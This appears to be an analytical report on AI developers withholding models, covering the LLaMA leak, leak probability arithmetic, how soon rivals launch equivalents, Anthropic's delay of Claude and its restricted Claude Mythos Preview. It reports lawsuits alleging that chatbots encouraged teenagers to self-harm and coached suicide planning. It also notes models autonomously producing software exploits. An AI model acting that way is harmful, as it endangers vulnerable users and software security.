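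Microsoft had made a similar deal with Inflection a few months earlier and hired Suleyman. Two start-ups whose founders had been frustrated over LaMDA had soon lost them to large companies. Few young firms could keep paying to train leading models. After its deal with Google, Character.AI stopped developing its own models and switched to open ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1.

Google's rehiring of the founders did not undo the effects of their first departure, because Character.AI stayed open to the public, run by the remaining staff. Those staff were unhappy too. Days after the founders left Character.AI, employees grilled Dominic Perella, the company's lawyer and new interim chief executive, about what would happen to the company.

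Google did get a good deal of work from Shazeer. It made him a co-leader of Gemini, and Dey and Cai (2026) report in *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* that he has been credited as a key figure in closing the gap with ChatGPT. But he stayed for less than two years. Chang (2026) reports in *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* that his job at OpenAI is to research methods of building models. De Freitas's last publicly reported employer is Google.

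Kahn writes that Shazeer probably made hundreds of millions of dollars from the 2024 deal. Google may have had good commercial reasons to pay so much, but the payment set an awkward example for engineers whose projects had been shelved. They could see that a colleague had left, launched a version of his own shelved project and come back much richer.

### Was Google right to wait?

Character.AI gives some idea of what could have gone wrong if Google had released LaMDA early. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that year, and she alleged that his intense relationship with the company's chatbots was to blame. Two families in Texas sued that December. One said their 17-year-old had begun to self-harm after a chatbot raised the subject.

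In January 2026 all the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The Florida court then dismissed her suit, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the chatbots had caused her son's death.

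The company introduced separate models for teenagers and other safeguards after the first lawsuits, but the allegations continued. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company's chatbots encouraged users to starve and harm themselves in conversations from 2025, some of them with children. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (2026), Oberoi could not reproduce this behaviour in October 2026, after the company had added more protections. A few days later, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it cited "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform unless it found a suitable buyer.

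These cases support Google's general view that a convincing chatbot was not ready for everyone. The number of people using Assistant strengthens this argument. If Google had added LaMDA to Assistant and it had seriously harmed one user in a million each month, that would have been about 500 people every month.

The lawsuits are weaker support for Google's actual reasoning. Its executives talked about safety and fairness in broad terms, and those who remembered Tay were afraid of offensive remarks. But the lawsuits are mostly about teenagers who grew attached to a chatbot that was friendly and always available. A review that looked for bias and hate speech could easily have passed such a product. Lemoine's belief that LaMDA was sentient was an early hint of how strongly people might respond to it, but Google treated the episode mainly as a breach of its rules.

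Character.AI also designed its product for role-play and companionship. Users might have formed far fewer attachments of this kind to an assistant that answers questions about the weather, even if it ran on the same model. We therefore can't infer from the lawsuits what would have happened if Google had released LaMDA.

In a case that reached a federal court in California in November 2026, a North Carolina couple allege that Google's chatbot Gemini, on a school-issued computer, drew their 13-year-old daughter into a "life-threatening obsession" and coached her in planning her suicide. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a product liability suit that accuses Google of negligently rolling out a dangerous version of Gemini. No court has yet tested these claims. If they are true, Google did not learn how to prevent this kind of harm during the years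 it held back its first chatbot.

Google was probably right that LaMDA wasn't ready in 2020 or 2021. But while it waited, it seems to have missed the danger that mattered most for young users, and engineers who left the company released a similar chatbot within about a year.

### Ideogram and Udio

Two other start-ups have founders with similar histories. Researchers who had worked on Imagen, Google's withheld image generator, founded Ideogram, which also makes images from written descriptions. Former DeepMind researchers who had worked on music founded Udio, which generates songs.

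Their choice of product is weak evidence that they left for the same reason as De Freitas and Shazeer, because people usually start companies in the field they know best. Many researchers have also left Google to found companies without any known dispute over a withheld system. Examples include Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop and, as Kahn mentions, Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the DeepMind veteran David Silver.

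The Character.AI case is convincing because colleagues heard the two men complain about LaMDA before they left, and because Shazeer later said publicly that a start-up offered a better chance of launching. Ideogram and Udio should count as departures over unreleased work only if a founder or colleague gives similar testimony. It would also help to know whether the researchers had asked for a release and what their managers had told them.

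## How do restricted models leak?

People who obtain leaked weights can run the restricted model itself, whereas the engineers who left Google over LaMDA had to spend about a year building another chatbot before the public could use one.

The best-documented leak is that of a Meta model in 2023. The evidence suggests it came from outside researchers the company had shared the model with, rather than from unhappy employees.

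### A week of restricted access

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models, the largest with 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), few researchers could afford to train or run large models, which slowed work on bias, toxicity and misinformation. Meta therefore let people at universities, governments, civil society groups and industry laboratories apply for the weights. It decided each application individually, and the licence forbade commercial use.

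Meta restricted access only loosely. It let approved applicants download the model's files and relied on them to follow the licence, whereas OpenAI and Google kept their newest models on their own servers.

Meta's restriction on LLaMA lasted about a week. On 3 March, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a torrent of the model, which let people download it from one another's computers. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates the post to the evening before. Somebody then proposed adding the link to Meta's code page, to "save bandwidth". The engineer Matthew Di Ferrante confirmed in The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* that the leaked files matched the official ones. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary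 model had leaked to the public.

Meta would not discuss where the leak came from. It said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it would keep sharing models with researchers in the same way (Nellis, *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims*). It also sent takedown requests, and Hugging Face removed copies of the model. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a website where programmers share code, about a project that helped people download LLaMA. GitHub applied the notice to the project and all its copies, a total of 403 repositories.

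None of this could recall the copies people already had, but the licence was better at keeping companies from using the model commercially. In an interview that June, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that no reputable company was trying to put LLaMA into its commercial products.

### Who leaked LLaMA?

Meta has not publicly named the leaker. The best evidence that it was someone Meta had approved is a unique identifier in the leaked copy, which Analytics India Magazine described as a means of tracing leaks. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who helped spread the model, also thought so. In an interview transcript he posted under the name shawwn, he said he did not think a Meta employee leaked it, and that Meta could probably identify the leaker from its own records.

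Presser was making an inference. An identifier shows whose copy leaked but not who posted it, and a colleague or a thief could have done so. But Zuckerberg gave much the same explanation, saying "by sharing it with so many researchers, it did leave the building."

Some people speculated at the time that a Meta employee was behind the leak, but no evidence has emerged that a disgruntled employee was responsible. Meta's researchers also had less to resent than LaMDA's builders, because the company had published their paper and was already giving the weights to outsiders. Zuckerberg described the freedom to share work as part of what Meta offers leading researchers.

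If the leaker was an approved applicant, Meta's weak point was its list of recipients, and better pay or a promised launch date for its staff would not have prevented the leak. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Zuckerberg in June that Meta "should have known" the model would spread widely. They asked how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them and whether it had considered offering an API instead. In July Meta (2023) disclosed that it had received more than 100,000 requests for access, but not how many it had granted.

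### What people built with the weights

LLaMA was of little use to most people at first because it hadn't been trained to hold conversations and the largest version needed expensive hardware. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told The Verge that computing power would be the main constraint on its use.

That constraint weakened within weeks. The programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote software that ran LLaMA on an ordinary MacBook, and someone else got a version working, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer. Stanford researchers fine-tuned the smallest model to follow instructions, creating Alpaca. Other groups trained the chatbots Vicuna, for about $300, and GPT4All, for about $100.

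These figures come from an internal memo by a Google researcher, which Patel and Ahmad (2023) published as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. The researcher wrote that experimenting with such models had once taken a major research organisation and now took "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop." The researcher also predicted that open models would overtake Google's, but Patel and Ahmad disagreed. The memo also listed language models that the chip company Cerebras had trained from scratch and released by the end of March, so hobbyists would soon have had models to work with even if LLaMA had never leaked, though perhaps not such good ones.

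Some of this activity did not depend on the leak. The software engineer Alfredo Ortega turned LLaMA into a chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that he said he had downloaded his copy legitimately. If so, Meta's approval process failed to prevent this kind of misuse even without a leak. The Stanford team, by contrast, held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta.

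After LLaMA leaked, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted floods of personalised spam and phishing. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied to such warnings in general that nobody seemed to have documented a case of malicious use. The senators pointed out that LLaMA would write a message from a supposed son begging for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that the model was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious user who looked for it.

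Biderman was more worried about trust. She argued that companies will find it harder to share anything if recipients break the terms of access. That fear is plausible in general, but Meta went on to share more.

### Why did Meta open Llama 2?

On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, the successor to the leaked model, with weights that anyone could use for research and most businesses could use commercially. The release included a version fine-tuned for conversation, which staff and outside testers had tried to provoke into unsafe answers. Meta justified the release by citing demand for the first model and arguing that many outside developers would find and fix problems faster, but it did not mention the leak.

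The leak probably made the decision easier. The Google researcher called Meta "the one clear winner" because outsiders were improving its technology for free, and Zuckerberg said their more efficient software had reduced the computing power Meta needed to run its own versions. Meta also had four months to see what happened when anyone could get such a model.

But Meta might well have released Llama 2 openly without any leak, because it was already inclined towards openness. The senators noted that its chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open source AI* reported that by June the company's internal discussion was mostly about how to release the next model. Zuckerberg said Meta had put off the question of commercial use for the first LLaMA because it was unsure about allowing it.

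The restriction on LLaMA failed in the sense that it did not end on Meta's own terms, but Meta lost little from the leak. A developer that withholds a model because it could help criminals, or because the developer plans to charge for access, could expect a leak to do more damage.

### Three other escapes

In October 2022 the start-up Runway published version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face. Stability AI, which had supplied the computing power, had been delaying that version while it dealt with concerns about misuse. It asked Hugging Face to take the files down. In a public thread titled *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face asked both companies for an explanation. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied that Runway had helped to create the model and was free to publish it. Stability AI withdrew its request.

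Runway had a good case for releasing the model, because Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credited Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich with leading the work. Stability AI had been trying to hold back a model that was not entirely its own, so the leak amounted to a dispute between partners over who could decide on its release. They might have avoided it by agreeing on release terms in writing before training began.

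In January 2024, an anonymous user posted online the weights of a model built by the French company Mistral. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. Mistral had built the model by further training Llama 2, and the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps to trace a file's source. Mensch responded lightly, suggesting that the poster might credit Mistral. The company already had better models, so the leak did it less harm than a leak of its newest model would have.

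In the third case, the leak let people use the model but didn't give them a copy of it. In November 2024, a group of artists testing OpenAI's unreleased video generator, Sora, put up a web page through which anyone could use it. They objected that OpenAI was getting unpaid testing and publicity from about 300 artists while controlling which of their videos they could share. OpenAI said that taking part was voluntary. It shut off access after about three hours, which it could do because the model had never left its computers. OpenAI released Sora to paying subscribers less than two weeks later.

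The Google memo also leaked when an anonymous person shared it on a public chat server. It contained a researcher's opinions about strategy but no model that anyone could run.

| Case | Who acted | Apparent motive | What escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2022 | A co-developer | To publish its own work | Weights |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Probably an approved recipient | Unknown | Weights |
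| Google memo, 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Information |
| Mistral's early model, 2024 | A customer's employee | Enthusiasm, according to Mistral | Weights |
| Sora, 2024 | Invited testers | Protest over unpaid work | Access, for about three hours |

No demoralised employee of a developer is known to have been the source in any of the cases where weights escaped. The Sora artists are the closest example. Their complaints about pay, credit and control would be familiar to an engineer whose work had been shelved, but they did not work for OpenAI. A developer that shares a model with outsiders therefore has to consider their morale too.

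The table includes only cases that became public. A spy or competitor who stole weights would have good reason to keep quiet, so the table provides little information about theft.

### The arithmetic of many holders

Even if nearly everyone with a copy of a model is trustworthy, a long list of recipients is dangerous. Suppose each holder leaks it with probability p. The chance that one particular holder keeps it private is 1 − p. If the holders act independently, the chance that all n of them do so is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is:

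1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each holder has a 0.1% chance of leaking the model, the chance of a leak is about 1% with ten holders, about 10% with a hundred and about 63% with a thousand. It passes 50% at 693 holders.

Under the formula, a developer with a thousand holders could reduce the chance of a leak to about 10% either by cutting the list to a hundred or by making each holder ten times as reliable. Cutting the list is usually easier to verify. The same reasoning is one argument for limiting how many employees can reach a company's secrets.

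The 0.1% is an illustration, because nobody has measured the real figure. The real figure must depend on time, since someone who can be trusted with a file for a week may not stay careful for three years. If each of a thousand holders had a 0.01% chance of leaking in any month, the chance of at least one leak within a year would be about 70%.

The formula's weakest assumption is that holders decide independently whether to leak. They read the same news and may share the same grievances, as the Sora artists did. Suppose there is an even chance of a public row over the developer. Without a row, nobody leaks, and with one, each of a thousand holders has a 0.2% chance of leaking. Each holder's average chance of leaking is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one leak falls from 63% to about 43%, because the potential leaks are all concentrated in the scenario with a row. This is limited comfort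 for the developer, since the risk rises to about 86% once a row starts.

Holders also influence one another. If a company traces a leaker and takes action, other holders may become more careful. If nothing seems to happen, as in the first few days after LLaMA leaked, they may conclude that the identifier in their copy is harmless. The official list can also understate the number of holders, since a laboratory with one approved account may have twenty people who can open the file. A thief can target whichever holder has the worst security.

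Giving many people access to a model is risky even when the weights stay on the developer's machines, as the unauthorised use of Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview showed in 2026.

### The unilateralist's curse

Some people leak or publish because they sincerely think it will do good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a group can get a bad outcome even when everyone in it means well. When any one of several people can take an action that affects everybody, the person most optimistic about it effectively decides for all. Bostrom and his colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse.

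The idea of the unilateralist's curse comes from auctions. The person who values an item most highly wins it and may therefore pay too much, as Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. In the version that Bostrom and colleagues developed, each of N people estimates an action's value to the world and acts if the estimate is positive. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If the action is in fact harmful and each person has a chance p of mistakenly thinking it good, the chance that somebody acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula as for leaks.

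Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four people and about 58% with five. The risk rises even though none of them is selfish or biased, because each extra person adds another chance of an unusually large error.

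Presser fits this description better than the anonymous leaker, whose motives are unknown. He thought the benefits of spreading AI would outweigh the harms by at least ten to one, and he helped thousands of people get LLaMA. The copies of GPT-2 followed the same pattern. Several groups had made one, and the two students at Brown University who chose to publish theirs decided for everyone. The most optimistic person can be right, as these students seem to have been.

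The curse fits the other cases less well. Runway was defending its claim to its own work, and the Sora artists were protesting their treatment.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can pool what they know before anyone acts. If they can't talk, each can demand stronger evidence as the group grows. In one version of the model, where good and bad actions are equally likely, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. In a group of two, each person should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and in a group of four, only on one above 1. People can also accept a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would agree, and still argue that the majority is wrong.

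For someone holding a restricted model, this means asking why all the other recipients have kept it private. Their silence is weaker evidence against publication than it seems, because many of them may favour publication but fear breaking the licence. A vote among recipients would also be biased, since people who apply for a model tend to be keen on it. Bostrom and colleagues similarly note that people who judged a technology harmful may never have acquired the means to use it, and they consider giving a vote to everyone the decision would affect.

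The main objection is that lone dissenters have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good. They add that the public might have voted for Ellsberg's leak even if his colleagues would not.

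## How soon does a rival launch what one developer withholds?

Even if nobody leaks a withheld system, a competitor can launch an equivalent. In the best-documented cases, this took between about three months and two years. Much of the difference comes from how the competitor developed its version.

### Copying, independent arrival and pre-emption

A competitor may copy the withheld system, using its developer's papers, the knowledge of former employees or the system's outputs. It may develop a similar system independently, because both companies are building on the same public research. Or it may already have its own product and launch it early to pre-empt a launch it expects from a rival.

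Dates are usually the best evidence of which of these happened. A copying project starts after the original becomes known, and the copy tends to share arbitrary details, such as the exact number of parameters. An independent project leaves papers, datasets or training runs that predate the original's announcement. Pre-emption changes the schedule, so the evidence is an internal plan with a later launch date, staff who were surprised by the new deadline, or a product less finished than the company intended.

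How a rival came to launch its system also affects whether and when it would have launched if the withheld system had never existed. A rival that copied the withheld system would have launched much later or not at all, while one that developed its own independently would have launched at about the same time. A company that launched to pre-empt a competitor would still have launched, but later.

A developer that keeps its methods secret can slow rivals that would copy them, but secrecy does little to stop a rival that has its own methods. To keep rivals from launching first, the developer has to influence what they believe about its plans, which is harder because a rumour can be enough to prompt a launch.

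### How long did it take to copy GPT-3?

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but never released the weights. People could use the model only through an API, which had a waiting list until November 2021. Ben Cottier studied how similar models spread in a 2022 project for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. For each model, he estimated when the developer produced it, what training cost, how many people worked on it and how well it performed compared with GPT-3. He counted a model as a replication if its developer trained it from scratch with the same architecture and it scored within 2% of the original on the same tests. Cottier called the 2% threshold somewhat arbitrary, and many of his figures are best guesses.

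DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, within seven months, but did not announce it for another year and kept it closed even then. The first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3 took 23 months, by Cottier's count. This was OPT-175B, which Meta published in May 2022. It had the same 175 billion parameters as GPT-3, and Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied. Cottier identified nine other models in GPT-3's class that did not seem to be deliberate copies.

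GPT-3 may have gone even longer than 23 months without an equal that outsiders could download. OPT-175B only just met the threshold for an equal, doing about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. In January 2023 Cottier added a note saying that OPT-175B was very likely significantly worse overall. EleutherAI's attempt to copy GPT-3 fell well short, using about a sixth as much computation.

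Two students had copied GPT-2 in six months, but GPT-3 needed roughly a hundred times as much computation. Cottier found that access to computing power was the main obstacle to building such models, followed by expertise. He estimated that OpenAI spent $12 million on GPT-3's final training run and $49 million including experiments, although the second figure could be from $15 million to $130 million. Two years later, Meta's final run for a similar model cost about a seventh as much, $1.7 million, mostly because chips had improved. Meta's core team had 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25. A developer that relies on expense to deter copiers therefore has less protection each year.

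Cottier thought that publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more than anything else to speed up the development of similar models, followed by sponsored computing and free training software. DeepMind and Google already had the computers and the staff, and mainly lacked the insight that such large models would be so useful. Cottier guessed that knowing about GPT-3 brought their work forward by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. He could not separate the effects of the paper, the hype and inside knowledge.

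If that guess is right, DeepMind would have built something like Gopher anyway, perhaps in mid-2021 instead of December 2020. Meta's model, however, came from a project to replicate GPT-3, so that project could not have existed without GPT-3.

Staff who leave take the same knowledge with them. Members of Anthropic's founding team did not need to work out how to train GPT-3 from a paper, because they had led that work at OpenAI (Anthropic, *Core views on AI safety*, 2023).

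### How far behind are open-weight models now?

More recent estimates compare the best closed models with the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the highest-scoring open-weight model, found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better, and averaged the gaps.

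This method is lenient toward open models. Because test scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open model as having caught up if that model beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. Epoch also reported the gap under a stricter rule, which required the open model's main score to be higher.

*How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests, eight of which have private questions. It estimated that open models were much further behind on the private tests than on the public ones. Epoch suggests that developers of open models may work harder to raise their scores on public tests, so the private results are probably a better guide to real ability.

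Other researchers have measured hacking ability, which matters most to developers that withhold a model because criminals could use it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives July 2026 results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute gave models short security tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate, from October.

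| Estimate | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 through most of 2025 |
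| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

These figures probably understate how long open models would take to match a withheld one. They measure the lag behind models that people could already use, and competitors can train their own models on those models' answers, which is called distillation. Distillation matters to companies with little computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If Anthropic let nobody outside the company use a model, those developers could not train on its answers.

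Some individual models also took longer to match than the average lag. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 when it came out in August 2025. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, more than eight months later. The average is shorter because Epoch measured an open model's lag only from when the best closed models had pulled ahead of it, and they did not pull far ahead of GPT-5 immediately.

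A competitor can take away much of the reason for withholding a model without matching it on every test. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the open-weight model GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. Yet *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that its successor, GLM 5.3, could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's products so successful. That may be enough for a customer or a criminal with an ordinary task.

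Another closed developer may also launch a similar model much sooner than any open developer does, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview. The lag of open models is therefore a poor guide to how soon a closed rival might launch.

### Image generators in 2022

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022 and let people in gradually from a waiting list. Google announced Imagen on 23 May and gave the public no access. Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion for anyone to download on 22 August, about four and a half months after the DALL-E 2 announcement and three months after Imagen's.

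Stable Diffusion was developed mostly independently of OpenAI's and Google's systems. Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser and three colleagues published the method behind it, latent diffusion, in December 2021, before either company announced its system. The method saves computing power by working on compressed versions of images. Training Stable Diffusion took about as much computation as EleutherAI's unsuccessful attempt to match GPT-3, but in image generation that was enough to compete with the leading companies.

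Stable Diffusion's developers used part of CLIP, a model that OpenAI had published, to interpret users' descriptions, and their documentation compares this design to that of Google's Imagen. Google and OpenAI had withheld their finished image generators but published ideas and components that made a competing one easier to build.

Stability AI would almost certainly have launched its image generator even if OpenAI and Google had kept everything about DALL-E 2 and Imagen secret. Its main method was older than those two restricted systems, and Midjourney had opened its own image generator to the public in July. The public would probably still have had a good image generator by the end of the year.

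OpenAI removed DALL-E 2's waiting list on 28 September, five weeks after Stable Diffusion's release. It said that experience with users had helped it improve its filters. That may be true, since it had invited a million people from the waiting list in July, but the timing also fits a response to competition.

OpenAI had used the months of restricted access to build safeguards. According to a New York Times column by Kevin Roose, which Tony (2023) reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*, the company blocked words related to nudity and graphic violence and reduced some of the model's biases. Roose reported that these measures prevented trouble, but that several executives, including Sam Altman, thought they were heavy-handed. The safeguards also applied only to OpenAI's own service, while anyone who downloaded Stable Diffusion could switch off its filter.

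### The first Claude and the launch of ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose not to release it. The company was only a year old and had about 50 employees. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that the team were in awe of what they had made, and that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, knew it could bring the company fame and fortune.

Amodei's main stated reason for the delay, given in a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026, was that a launch might have set off an arms race and left too little time to build such systems safely. Anthropic explained in March 2023 that it had prioritized using Claude for safety research, and was now deploying it because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. This was an odd condition for ending a delay, because the gap could narrow only if somebody else released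 something better.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had been planning to release its new model, GPT-4, in early 2023, along with some chatbots. In mid-November, according to Roose's column, an executive told surprised employees to release a chatbot in two weeks. They updated an unreleased one based on an improved version of GPT-3 and launched it as ChatGPT 13 days later. Roose's sources said that some executives feared rivals would launch their own chatbots first. The executives also hoped to use feedback from an early release to improve GPT-4.

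*Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report published in Daily Sabah, reports that the rival was Anthropic. Four people familiar with the matter said that Altman ordered the rush because of rumours about Anthropic's chatbot. If they are right, Anthropic helped to start the race it was trying to avoid, because OpenAI had heard about the chatbot and had no assurance that Anthropic would keep holding it back.

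These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and Reuters published its report more than three years after the launch, when both companies were preparing to go public. However, Roose described the two-week deadline and the fear of rivals only two months after the launch. The evidence that the launch was meant to pre-empt rivals is therefore good, but the evidence that Anthropic in particular prompted it is weaker.

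The decision to hurry is easy to understand. Suppose OpenAI thought there was a probability q that a rival would launch before its own planned date. Let L be the cost of coming second and C the cost of launching early with an older model. Launching early is worthwhile if:

q × L > C

The rumour raised q. C must have looked small, since the chatbot already existed and some employees expected the public to find it boring. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped earlier that year. Anthropic could have lowered q by publicly promising not to launch before a certain date, but OpenAI would have had to believe it. A promise might also have encouraged OpenAI to launch, since OpenAI would have learned that nobody else was serving the market.

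OpenAI would very probably have released a chatbot even without a rumour. Daily Sabah reports that officials had considered launching one with GPT-4 in March 2023, so the rush brought the launch forward by perhaps three and a half months. Other companies then hurried too, including Google with Bard. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

Amodei thinks the world "gained a few months" from his decision not to release Claude in the summer of 2022. This is plausible, because if a mere rumour of Claude could make OpenAI launch within two weeks, an actual release that summer would presumably have made it hurry too. But Claude might have attracted as little attention as BlenderBot, in which case holding it back delayed nothing. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

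### What did the delay cost Anthropic?

Perrigo writes that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei called it "very commercially expensive" and said the company had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. He has some reason to describe the sacrifice as large, since it supports Anthropic's reputation for caution. Still, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users within about two months, and Anthropic could have competed for many of them.

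According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI and then began to pull ahead in late 2025, helped by its coding product, Claude Code. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion by August 2026. Most of its success has come from business customers, so it may never have recovered the consumer market it gave up. Even so, a developer can lose the first market for a technology and do very well in a later one, as long as investors keep funding it in the meantime.

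Delay also brought Anthropic some benefits. Perrigo found that many people concerned about AI safety saw the decision as evidence that the company would put safety ahead of money and acclaim. That reputation could help Anthropic hire, particularly researchers who would hesitate to join a less cautious company.

It is unclear whether anyone left Anthropic over the decision. Perrigo, who spent three days at the company's headquarters and interviewed Amodei and nine senior employees, mentions no such departure. This is weak evidence, because current employees are unlikely to volunteer stories about colleagues who quit in frustration. Anthropic's staff probably had less reason to be angry than Google's did over LaMDA. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI together and chosen colleagues who shared their concerns about safety. The staff could also keep working on Claude, and the wait was less than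 a year.

### Does restraint only hand the market to a rival?

Amodei compared his decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would do best by cooperating but each has a reason to betray the other. On this view, if both AI companies wait, they have time to make their systems safer. If only one waits, the main effect is that it loses customers and revenue to the other company, which may be less careful and releases the technology anyway.

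The more rivals a developer has, the sooner one of them is likely to launch what it withholds. Suppose each competitor would launch an equivalent after 12 months on average, with the same chance of launching in any month. With four competitors working independently instead of one, the average wait for the first launch falls from 12 months to three, and the chance of a launch within six months rises from about 39% to about 86%. As with the unilateralist's curse, the outcome depends on whichever company acts first.

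Competitors' launch decisions are not fully independent, since companies read the same papers and watch one another. A launch by one can bring forward launches by the rest, as ChatGPT's did. That strengthens the case for not going first, because a company that waits may delay several launches at once. But the value of waiting can disappear suddenly if one competitor decides to launch.

The case for a short delay is that it gives people time to prepare. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before others get similar abilities without the same safeguards. On this view, a delay of a few months would be enough if defenders could repair the most serious software flaws in that time.

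A delay achieves more when the preparations made during it also protect people from rival systems. Most of OpenAI's work on filters for DALL-E 2 protected only its users, so it did nothing about Stable Diffusion. Repairing a security flaw in a web browser, by contrast, protects users whichever model an attacker has. A short head start is therefore much more useful to a developer worried about hacking than to one worried about offensive images, for which there is no equivalent repair.

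Published software fixes can help attackers target computers that haven't been updated. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM 5.3 had used published Firefox fixes to produce working attacks on six releases that lacked them, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore benefit from a developer's restraint only if they get their fixes onto users' computers before anyone can exploit the published versions.

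## What happened when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, but decided not to release it generally because it was so good at hacking. It let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. On 9 June, 63 days later, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. In the meantime, outsiders had used Mythos Preview without permission, and OpenAI had launched a model that looked about as good at hacking.

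### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model, the company first held a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage internal systems. Testing then showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Both attackers and defenders of software can use that skill.

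Outsiders learned of the model in March, when Anthropic accidentally made public a draft blog post that called Mythos "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that shares in several security companies fell 5% to 11% after the news. Because of the leak, competitors knew much more about Mythos than OpenAI had known about the first Claude in 2022.

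Anthropic's restricted-access programme, Project Glasswing, began with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On its *Project Glasswing* page, Anthropic promises up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

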